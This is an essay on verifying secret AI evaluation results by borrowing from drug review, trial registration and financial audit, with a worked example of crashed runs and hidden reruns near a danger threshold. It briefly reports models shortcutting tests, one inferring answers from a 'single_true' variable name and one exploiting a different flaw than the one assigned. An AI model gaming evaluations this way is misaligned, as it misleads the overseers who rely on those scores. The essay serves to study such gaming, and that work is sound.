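# Verifying secret AI evaluation results: what drug regulation, trial registration and financial audit can teach

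## What has to be verified, and why the evidence is secret

AI developers test each new model before they release it and publish some of the results in a safety report called a system card. They usually test with an evaluation suite, a set of tasks with scoring rules that measures what a model can do. Many suites are public, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, but others are kept inside the company. A developer may therefore announce that its model scored below the level considered dangerous when nobody outside the company has seen the tasks, the answers or the records of the test.

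Such a claim rests on sealed evidence, meaning evidence that a checker may inspect but the public cannot. A checker is any outside party that tests the claim, such as a regulator, an auditor or an independent evaluator. Medicine and finance have dealt with sealed evidence for decades, and their methods are a limited guide to checking a secret AI evaluation suite.

### Inside a secret suite

Secret suites that measure how well a model does AI research and engineering are among the most consequential, because a model that does this work well could speed up the building of its successors. The developer can readily draw tasks from its own past work, such as a bug that held up an experiment or code that ran too slowly. Staff package each problem with the files a model needs and write a scoring program. As the model works through the tasks, the test software records its commands, their output and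 any errors in a run log. The scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, the passes add up to a score, and the developer bases a public claim on that score. Outsiders usually see only the score and the claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two suites of this type. The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to solve. It also includes six tasks in which the model must rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that researchers had found earlier, with no hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 successes out of 41. OpenAI placed this below its "indicative threshold" for High capability in AI self-improvement, one of the danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling risky abilities.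 The card gives the type of test, the number of bugs and the model's score, but not the bugs themselves, the surrounding code, the scoring program or the run logs.

The other suite, KernelGen 1P, tests whether a model can write fast kernels (the low-level programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips) for OpenAI's own hardware. OpenAI describes what the model receives and which shortcuts count as invalid, such as spoofing the speed benchmark. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the hardware as well as the tasks.

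### Why developers keep the tasks secret

One reason for secrecy is contamination. If test tasks leak into a model's training, its score can't be trusted. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment with GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems written to mirror a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on the new problems. OpenAI found another case in ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra was given the description of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and exploited that one instead. OpenAI warned that the model's perfect score might be inflated, and built an internal version of the test that uses only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

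Companies also keep evaluations secret for commercial reasons. Publishing a test suite made from a company's past work exposes its code, its research methods and sometimes its chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, accepts that many safety-relevant details are "legitimately confidential". Sometimes the confidential material belongs to people outside the company. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly.

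Some tasks would also be dangerous to publish. OpenAI has a suite of 22 hacking challenges, 21 of which rely on flaws that the software makers had not yet had the chance to fix, and it withholds the names of the affected products. It also keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios from the public, but it showed them to selected outside parties for feedback. Contamination, commercial secrecy and hazard are good reasons to keep tasks from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to keep them from a checker who works under confidentiality terms, even though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

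Secrecy has drawbacks even when there are good reasons for it. Cruz and Aji observe that people who cannot see the tasks have trouble working out why a score changed or what it means.

### Sealed from the public, or from the party under test

Cruz and Aji propose testing language models with the equivalent of a sealed exam paper. Organisers would keep the tasks, and even the types of task, secret from developers until testing is over. Developers would hand over their models, or commit to a fixed version, before seeing anything. A central team would run every model under the same conditions and then publish the tasks and the scoring code.

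The public never sees the tasks in an internal evaluation suite. The developer wrote the tasks, knows the answers, trains the model and runs the test. Keeping the tasks off the web stops copies from accidentally entering the training data, but it does not protect outsiders against the developer itself, which could train on the tasks to raise the score or arrange the test to lower it.

Some tests are sealed against both. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, keeps a "semi-private" set of tasks for scoring models. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 after stating that it had trained only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, when it had also trained on the public test tasks. It could still report a meaningful result because the foundation had scores from the semi-private set, on which the model had not trained.

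### A running example

A hypothetical developer has a secret suite of 400 engineering tasks from its own past work. Its new model attempts each task once. The developer has set a danger threshold of 200 successes (50%), at which it would have to treat the model as hazardous and add costly safeguards. It reports 184 successes (46%) and announces that the model is below the threshold.

The records list the other 216 tasks as failures. In 40 of them, the test software crashed before the model had finished. Those 40 runs could make the public claim wrong without anyone lying, because the model is only 16 successes short of the threshold. If the developer repeated the crashed runs and the model succeeded in 16 of them, the total would reach 200. If the developer left the crashed runs out altogether, the score would be 184 out of 360, or 51.1%, which is above the threshold.

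This developer benefits from a low score, but a high score helps with advertising, and real companies have both incentives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model, promotes a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. According to a news report by EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation recorded that figure with one set-up and 62.7% with its standard one. The 37-point gap came from how the testers connected the model to the test and ran it. A company that wants a high score has an incentive to search for the better set-up, while one that hopes to stay under a danger threshold can stop searching. Researchers call this search elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, training and computing budget.

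Crossing a threshold can disrupt a company's own work, which gives the company an incentive to report that its model is below the threshold. When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack ability, the company's framework required safeguards even for use by its own staff, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. Companies do not always give in to this incentive. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, its first publicly released model with that rating. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for admitting this "rather than dodging". Reassuring announcements most need checking, because they are harder to believe than announcements against the company's own interest.

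### Five questions for a checker

"Is the score right?" is too vague to check. It breaks up into five questions, and each calls for different evidence.

1. Was this the test that was promised? The developer may have changed the tasks, the threshold or the rule for crashed runs after seeing how the model did. If the danger line stood at 45% when testing began, a score of 46% was over it.
2. Does the number follow from the data? A checker with the table of 400 results can count the passes and see how the developer treated the crashes.
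3. Do the data match what happened? The table may record a failure where the log contains a working solution that the scoring program misread. It may also hold a result for a task that nobody ran.
4. Was anything left out? The developer may have run the whole suite three times and reported the lowest score. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that companies tried up to 27 private versions of a model on a popular public leaderboard and then disclosed only the best.
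5. Does the test measure what is claimed? OpenAI retired an older research test, OPQA, partly because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. Every impossible task counts as a failure, so a faulty suite can make a capable model look safe.

A good answer to one question provides little evidence about the others. The hypothetical developer could fix its rules in advance, count correctly, log honestly and omit nothing, and still have a test suite so badly built that no model could reach 50%.

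None of them can be settled from the score alone. OpenAI also retired a test in which models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target. Only one of the five candidates was correct, and the model was not supposed to know how many were. Staff who read the transcripts found that some versions of the model had worked this out from a software variable whose name contained "single_true", which no one without the logs could have noticed.

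The same system card contains a small example of good practice on omissions. OpenAI ran a protein-prediction test on two versions of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.40 and 0.35 against a threshold of 0.60. It disclosed both scores and put the higher one in its table, which is the cautious choice when a high score is a cause for concern.

### Error and fraud

A false claim can be a mistake or a deliberate attempt to mislead. Many mistakes in AI system cards are publicly known, mostly because the developers corrected them. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, nineteen days after publication because it had configured the test wrongly. Anthropic (2026) admitted, in the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, that it had described a grading change it had not yet applied to the runs behind the published scores. The Opus 4.5 correction concerned a mistake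 about what had gone into training. None of these cases shows any sign of fraud, and the companies were right to publish their corrections.

Honest errors can still bias results in one direction. If the invented developer's model had scored 52%, its engineers would probably have searched the crashed runs right away for a reason to doubt the result. At 46%, they have less cause to look. Developers therefore tend to fix mistakes that produce bad news but can unintentionally leave those that produce good news uncorrected for a long time.

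Recounting the results will catch a slip in the arithmetic, but it can miss fraud, because a dishonest developer could alter the logs so that every recount comes to exactly 184. To catch that, the checker needs evidence that the developer does not control, or has to watch the test. Brundage and colleagues build this difference into four assurance levels for AI audits. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level can the auditor rule out deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

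### Three older systems of checking

In drug review, a company that has run trials of its own product, called the sponsor, seeks permission to sell it by giving the regulator a large confidential file. In the United States, this file normally includes patient-level data, meaning each participant's record in a form that can be reanalysed. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration rerun the main analyses, and inspectors visit hospitals to compare the file with the original charts. Drug review is strongest at checking whether the reported number follows from the data, whether the data match what happened, and whether the trial measured a real benefit to patients. Because sponsors want to report few side effects as well as large benefits, reviewers are also familiar with the problem of a reassuringly low count.

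Trial registration was a response to a different problem, selective reporting. Sponsors and researchers published trials that went well and left others unpublished, or reported a different main outcome from the one they had named in advance (outcome switching). A registry is a public list on which researchers enter a trial and its main outcome before the results exist. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered. Registration helps outsiders check whether a published result comes from the promised test and whether any results are missing. It can do little about false data, because a registry does not hold patients' records.

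In a financial audit, a company's managers draw up the accounts and an outside auditor examines the ledgers, contracts and bank records behind them. Shareholders read the auditor's opinion but don't see the ledgers. Brundage and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can share sensitive information under controlled terms. Auditors mainly check whether the figures follow from the books, whether the books match real transactions, and whether anything is missing. Omissions are hardest to detect among debts, because a company gains from reporting too little and an omitted loan leaves no entry to examine. Published accounting standards settle most of what counts as profit or debt before the year begins, so auditors seldom have to ask whether profit was the right thing to measure.

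## Fixing the test before the result is known

A checker can tell whether a developer ran the test it promised only if the developer recorded the promise before seeing the score. Drug trials have the most developed system for this. Researchers use a series of dated documents to specify which outcome they will measure, how they will analyze it and how they will handle missing data. They finish nearly all of these documents before anyone knows whether the drug works.

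### How sponsors tie a trial down

Before testing a drug meant to prevent heart attacks, the sponsor writes a protocol, a full plan covering who may join the trial, what dose they take, how long doctors follow them and what the doctors measure. The protocol also names the primary endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeds or fails. A specific endpoint, such as "a heart attack or death from heart disease within three years", leaves very little room to choose later what counts as success, unlike a vague one such as "better heart health". The researchers also report secondary outcomes, such as blood pressure or days in hospital, but a good result on one of them is not supposed to turn a trial that failed on its primary endpoint into a success.

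Before the first patient joins, the sponsor copies the main points of the protocol into a public registry. The registry dates the entry and keeps earlier versions, so a reader can see whether and when the sponsor edited the endpoint.

The statistical analysis plan goes into more detail, fixing which test the statisticians will use, which patients they will count, and how they will handle patients who drop out. Dropouts raise the same difficulty as the 40 crashed runs in the running example. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The statisticians can therefore settle these questions quite late in the trial without knowing which answer would favour the drug.

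After the last patient's final visit, staff correct errors, chase missing entries and then lock the database so that nobody can change it. The statisticians then learn which patient received which treatment, a step called unblinding. This happens after the lock because anyone who knew the treatments earlier could settle doubtful cases in the drug's favour. The FDA's dispute over the vasculitis drug Tavneos centres on a suspicion that this happened. After unblinding, the statisticians run the analysis they planned, and the sponsor posts the results in the registry beside the original entry.

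### The odds of a lucky outcome

These precautions guard against luck as well as dishonesty. Suppose the heart drug does nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time, so a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any single outcome. If the researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

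Outcomes in a real trial overlap. For example, people who have heart attacks also spend more days in hospital. So the true figure is usually below 40%, though still well above 5%. Researchers who look at all ten outcomes and write their paper about the one that "worked" may sincerely believe it was the most important one all along.

### Journals, the law and the regulator

Trial registration got much of its force from a rule set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The rule required trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 to be registered before the first patient joined.

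American law followed in 2007. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the duty to register trials and submit results to Section 801 of that year's FDA Amendments Act and a later federal rule. The duty covers most trials of drugs and medical devices beyond the earliest stage, and results are normally due a year after the trial ends. The rule also requires sponsors to post the protocol and the statistical analysis plan with the results, although they may black out trade secrets. According to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a compliance tracker at the University of Oxford, the law effectively came into force only for trials whose results were due after January 2018.

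Enforcement is still limited. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had just sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, asking them to comply voluntarily. The agency can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. But it issued its first public notice of noncompliance only in 2021, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* calls its enforcement "sporadic". FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones by the spring of 2026. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported further letters to Duchesnay and Addex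 Pharma in October.

In Europe too, fewer than half of the mid- and late-stage drug trials required to report results under EU rules fully complied on time, according to a study described in Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Some sponsors uploaded summaries with no data on the primary endpoint, and others redacted that data. The European Medicines Agency promised better guidance and monitoring in a reply quoted in TranspariMED's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*.

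A registry records a trial's endpoint but does not judge whether it is a good one. A sponsor can ask the FDA to review the design of a major trial before it begins, through a special protocol assessment. If the agency agrees that the design could support approval, it can withdraw its agreement later only in limited circumstances, such as when an important new scientific problem comes to light. This partly protects the sponsor if the agency changes its mind, and it lets the agency reject a weak test before anyone spends years running it.

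### Fewer successes after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that naming outcomes in advance changes results. It covers the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

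Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have published nearly half of these trials as successes, and the drop after 2000 might have largely disappeared.

The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. The registered trials all came later, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. They found little support for some rival explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before, 64% after). Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to improve outcomes, and the institute had become more directly involved in running its trials.

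Another difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, going by the start years that Kaplan and Irvin list. Researchers registered these trials before publication, but in some cases perhaps only after starting to collect data. Very large trials also often find no significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them from many areas of medicine, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

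Some psychology journals publish Registered Reports. Before the results exist, reviewers judge the study plan and the journal commits to publishing the paper. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers from the same period. The first hypothesis found support in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap may come from researchers choosing the format for ideas they already doubted. The format also removes the journal's preference for positive results, so fixing the plan does not account for the whole gap. Even so, it seems implausible that psychologists' hypotheses are correct 96% of the time.

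### Registration exposes switching without preventing it

A registered endpoint is only useful if someone compares it with the published paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had named before the trial began, and sent the journal a correction letter whenever the two differed without explanation. They accepted openly declared changes, because researchers often have good reasons to change an outcome.

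Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter, a figure that includes minor discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary outcomes. They also contained 365 outcomes that the researchers had added without declaring them as new, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues did not try to establish motives or harm. An earlier review that they cite found discrepancies in the primary outcome in a median of 31% of trials. In the underlying studies that could check the effect, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials.

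The journals had all endorsed guidelines that forbid undeclared switching, yet they published only 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors defended switching. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching was acceptable if it left the main results unchanged. The team took one to seven hours to check each trial, which helps explain why ordinary readers don't do it.

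Regulators don't always hold a sponsor to its primary endpoint either. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports an analysis of 210 drugs that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021. For 21 of them, at least one primary endpoint had failed in a pivotal trial, one of the main trials offered as evidence. The FDA had a good reason in 13 of these cases, because another pivotal trial had succeeded. But it also cited secondary or exploratory outcomes in 10 cases and a favourable analysis devised after the fact in 7, and some drugs fall into more than one of these groups. According to HCPLive's *1 in 10 FDA approved drugs miss primary end point*, the FDA approved four drugs based on a single pivotal trial that had missed all its primary endpoints.

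Outsiders could count these cases because the sponsors had named their endpoints in advance and the FDA had published its reasons. A developer might also have good reasons for releasing a model that exceeds the danger threshold the developer set, but registration would at least force it to give them.

### Five runs, one report

An AI developer can benefit from luck in much the same way by repeating a test. Suppose the model in the running example has a true success rate of 52%, just over the danger threshold of 50%. It would average 208 successes on the 400 tasks. If every attempt has the same 52% chance of success and no attempt affects another, the standard deviation of the score is about 10 (the square root of 400 × 0.52 × 0.48), so the model scores below 200 about one time in five.

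If each run has an 80% chance of scoring at least 200, the chance that five independent runs all do so is 0.80⁵, or about 33%. The developer therefore has about a 67% chance of getting at least one score below 200, which it could report as if it were the only one.

More runs are a good thing if the developer decides in advance how to combine them. On the same assumptions, four possible rules give very different results:

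| Rule | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 52% | Chance of flagging a model with a true rate of 48% |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 23% |
| Lowest of five runs | 67% | under 0.1% |
| Average of five runs | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Highest of five runs | under 0.1% | 72% |

Averaging five runs is far more reliable than running the test once. Taking the highest score is the most cautious rule, but it would impose costly safeguards on many models that are in fact below the threshold. A developer could reasonably register either rule. An outsider who sees only one score can't tell which of the four rules produced it.

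Hidden runs are most worrying when the reported score is just below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 52% would score 184 or lower in only about 1% of runs, and the chance of at least one such score in five runs is a little under 5%. For the reported 184, a checker should probably worry more about the 40 crashes than about hidden runs.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. In a real suite, some tasks are easy and others are beyond the model. If the model always solved 158 tasks, always failed 142 and had an even chance on each of the remaining 100, it would still average 208, but its scores would vary only half as much. The chance of a score below 200 would fall to about 4% for a single run and 20% for at least one of five runs. Shared faults have the opposite effect, making an unusually low score more likely, because a problem such as a slow server can spoil dozens of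 attempts in the same run. But if the same fault persists through all five runs, they no longer give five independent chances of a low score.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how picking the best of several private variants affects public leaderboards. Its example is the 27 variants that, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested before launching Llama 4. Variants of the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. Across the degrees of similarity that Yang and Chen considered, the 27 variants needed the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent tries.

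That range is too wide for an outsider to make a reliable correction. To narrow it, they would need to know how many variants the company tried and how similar the scores were, and the company normally discloses neither. A registry entry for every planned run would show the number of variants.

### Early attempts in AI research

AI research has little tradition of preregistration, which means publicly recording a plan before collecting data. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require it and argues that they should. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for behavioural experiments on AI systems. To show why one is needed, she tested whether language models display anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis.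 Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect.

Vaccaro's template covers the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, limits on computing and retries, the treatment of unusable answers, and how many versions of the experiment the researcher tried beforehand. The economist John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to keep searching until something works. She is right, but cheap experiments also make preregistration easier to fake. A researcher can run everything first and register the winning version afterwards, and the template relies on the researcher to admit it. Recruiting patients for a drug trial takes months and leaves traces in many hospitals, whereas a developer could run a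 secret suite overnight on its own computers.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose registering the plan before the model exists. They want to stop researchers who use language models to label data from adjusting the prompts until they get the finding they want. They built two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model had to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common. They tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models and noted which ones produced a false finding.

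On 25 March 2026 they registered the whole procedure, including a rule for deciding which future model would count. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the first to qualify. Of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Seven is a small sample, but in a wider analysis of 20 models, about 73% of the false findings also failed to carry over to the next model.

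A developer could apply the idea by registering its test before it finishes training a model. The protection would be weaker, because the developer decides what the next model will be and can test unfinished versions during training, but it would still be better than an undated plan.

A registry of plans for AI tests also has to allow repairs. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes an audit of prediction systems in which the researchers registered the evaluation rules in advance. They logged 147 amendments, recorded how they had verified each one, and stopped four faulty launches. The log lets a reader distinguish a software repair from a new threshold that someone set after seeing a score.

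### What to register for a secret suite

A plan for the running example would need to settle at least eight things:

| Item | What the developer fixes | What this guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Suite version | The exact 400 tasks | Replacing tasks that the model solves |
| Model version | The exact model, including its safety training | Testing a weaker model than the one it releases |
| Tools | Prompts, software and internet access | Withholding a tool that real users would have |
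| Computing budget | Time and computation per task | Cutting attempts short |
| Number of attempts | Tries per task, number of runs, how to combine them | Reporting the lowest run |
| Exclusions | What happens to crashed runs | Choosing the treatment with the best result |
| Scoring | The scoring program and when staff may overrule it | Rechecking only the successes |
| Threshold | 200 successes, and what follows at that point | Moving the line |

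In the running example, the result would depend on the exclusion rule. If the developer reran the 40 crashed tasks and the model solved them at the same rate as the 360 it finished, about 20 would succeed and the total would be around 204. Thomas and colleagues' template suggests rerunning an unusable output once with identical settings and, if it is still unusable, treating it in a way fixed in advance. The template also sets a failure rate above which the researcher must abandon the model. A developer should not be able to abandon a test of a dangerous ability so easily, but it could promise to repair the software and repeat the whole run if more than, say, 2% of attempts crashed. With 40 crashes in 400 attempts, the developer in the example would have had to repeat the whole run.

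*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, covers whether an evaluation's makers registered its design, including how they would select the tasks, before they built it. This matters for a suite drawn from a company's past work, because staff who already know which tasks are hard for current models could fill the suite with them and keep scores low for years.

Registration can't fix a weak plan. A developer could register a plan that allows ten minutes of computing per task, follow it exactly and report a reassuringly low score. A competent reviewer would have to read the plan and object before testing began, as the FDA can when a sponsor asks it to assess a trial design.

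*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the first detailed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, partly covers fixing the test in advance. For full marks, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before or after the test. In the standard's sample text, a developer registers its 60% threshold with an outside party in advance. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong, or full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

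### Registering in confidence

Most of such a plan can be public from the start. Publishing the number of tasks, the number of runs, the crash rule and the threshold would not help a competitor or contaminate a later model. The tasks themselves, the scoring program and perhaps some of the tools need to stay secret. The developer could deposit these with an outside party that records the date, or publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly lets a developer leave sensitive details out of a report if it confirms that it gave them to an independent party, which then vouches for them.

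Drug and device regulation has precedents for delayed disclosure. A sponsor can keep its statistical analysis plan private during a trial and publish it with the results. ClinicalTrials.gov also accepts registrations for trials of medical devices that the FDA has not yet cleared or approved, and normally withholds them from the public until the FDA clears or approves the device. If a device never reaches the market, the registration may stay hidden permanently. An AI registry with the same rule would hide the tests of every model that a company decided not to release, including any it held back because the results were alarming.

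A fixed deadline would avoid this. The developer could promise to post a result, or explain why there is none, within 90 days of the planned test, whether or not it releases the model. It could give a checker the sealed part of the plan at the same time, and publish the tasks once it retires the suite. If the developer registered and ran five tests but posted only one score, the other four would show up as overdue. A checker would still need the developer's computing records to find runs that were never registered.

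## Rerunning the analysis from the raw data

A checker can see from a registered plan which calculation to expect, but has to redo it from the patients' records to find out whether it gives the reported number. Drug regulators in the United States and Japan can do this because sponsors must submit the records in a form a computer can analyse. European regulators have mostly worked from summaries.

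### What a sponsor sends the FDA

For trials that began after 17 December 2016, the FDA requires patient-level data in standard electronic formats, which a non-profit called CDISC maintains. One group of files holds what the hospitals collected, with a row for each event or measurement, such as a blood pressure of 150 over 90 for patient 1047 at the week 8 visit. Another group holds data that the sponsor has prepared for analysis. For the heart drug, this could be a table with one row per patient, giving the treatment, the number of days until a heart attack or death from heart disease, and whether the main analysis includes the patient.

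Turning the collected data into the analysis table requires many small decisions. Suppose a patient moved away after 14 months, and a relative later reported that the patient had a fatal heart attack in month 30. The sponsor can record the patient as dead at 30 months or as well when last seen at 14 months. A reviewer with only the analysis table would see one of these entries and have no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

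The sponsor therefore also sends a definition file, which explains how it derived each column, and the programs behind its main results. A reviewer's guide describes any oddities in ordinary prose, such as a hospital that used a different blood test. The programs don't have to run on the agency's computers. FDA statisticians mostly read them to learn how the sponsor got its figures, and then write their own.

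### Reproducing the result, then trying to break it

The statisticians first try to reproduce the result for the primary endpoint. If they get a different number, they ask the sponsor to explain. The cause may be minor, such as a different rule for rounding dates, but a result that depends on such a rule is fragile.

They then vary the assumptions about missing data. Suppose 1,000 people took the heart drug and 1,000 took a placebo, with 100 heart attacks in the drug group and 135 in the placebo group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1.5% of the time, so the result is statistically significant. But 40 people in the drug group dropped out, and the sponsor counted them all as having had no heart attack.

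A tipping-point analysis finds how wrong that assumption must be before the conclusion fails. If the statisticians add heart attacks to the drug group one at a time, the result stops being significant at the seventh. At the drug group's ordinary rate of about 10%, the 40 dropouts would have had around four. The claim therefore fails only if these dropouts had nearly twice the usual risk and nobody who left the placebo group had a heart attack. The calculation doesn't show whether this happened, but it narrows the dispute to a medical question, which the reviewers can investigate by looking at why people left. Dropouts who left with chest pain are more worrying than those who moved house.

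Reviewers also change which patients are included in the analysis. They put back those the sponsor removed, or leave out the largest hospital to see whether it produced the whole effect. They also test subgroups, which need particular caution because anyone who divides a trial in enough ways will find a group in which the drug seems to fail. ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks, demonstrated this by dividing patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall but appeared slightly harmful for Geminis and Libras.

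A checker, like a sponsor, can be misled by luck. Registries are meant to stop sponsors from trying many analyses and reporting the one that suits them, and a checker who tries twenty reanalyses and reports the most damaging is doing the same thing. Checkers should therefore also fix their main analyses in advance and label later ones as exploratory.

### The Anturane trial and its 71 exclusions

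In the late 1970s the drug company Ciba-Geigy sponsored a trial of the gout drug sulfinpyrazone (Anturane) in people who had recently had a heart attack. The investigators reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that it sharply reduced sudden deaths. FDA reviewers re-examined the individual cases, mostly on paper, and Temple and Pledger (1980) published their objections in the same journal as *The FDA's Critique of the Anturane Reinfarction Trial*.

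Part of the problem was which patients the investigators counted. They had randomly assigned 1,629 patients to the drug or a placebo, then removed 71 on the grounds that those patients should never have been admitted to the trial.

| Patients | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,558 the investigators kept | 64 of 775 (8.3%) | 85 of 783 (10.9%) | about 7% |
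| The 71 they removed | 10 of 38 (26.3%) | 4 of 33 (12.1%) | about 12% |
| All 1,629 | 74 of 813 (9.1%) | 89 of 816 (10.9%) | about 20% |

The 71 excluded patients were split fairly evenly between the two groups, 38 and 33, but excluding them removed ten deaths from the drug group and only four from the placebo group. The investigators may have had a sound medical reason for each exclusion. But they made the exclusions after treatment had been assigned, when they could have known who had died, and the overall effect was to make the drug look better.

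The main claim was about sudden deaths, and which deaths counted as sudden depended on how the investigators classified them. The reviewers found that the investigators had applied their definitions inconsistently, and that the errors mostly favoured the drug. The FDA did not approve sulfinpyrazone for use after heart attacks. Reaching this result required only the records of the people whom the published analysis had left out, without new patients or a more advanced statistical method.

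### Aducanumab and the limits of access

People with access to the same data can still disagree about what they mean. Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,640 people in each. It stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. After more data came in, people on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 0.39 points (22%) less than those on placebo on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, while those on the high dose in ENGAGE had done very slightly worse than those on placebo.

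The FDA's clinical reviewers considered EMERGE strong evidence that the drug worked. They accepted that ENGAGE had failed because fewer of its patients had received the full dose for long enough and a few had declined unusually fast. The agency's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, had the same files but concluded that they did not contain substantial evidence of a benefit. He thought that the two trials contradicted each other and that the reasons for discounting ENGAGE came only after everyone knew it had failed. Side effects visible on brain scans may also have let some patients in EMERGE guess that they were on the drug.

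A panel of outside advisers largely sided with Massie. Asked whether EMERGE on its own provided strong evidence, eight voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, but on different grounds. The drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would abandon the drug.

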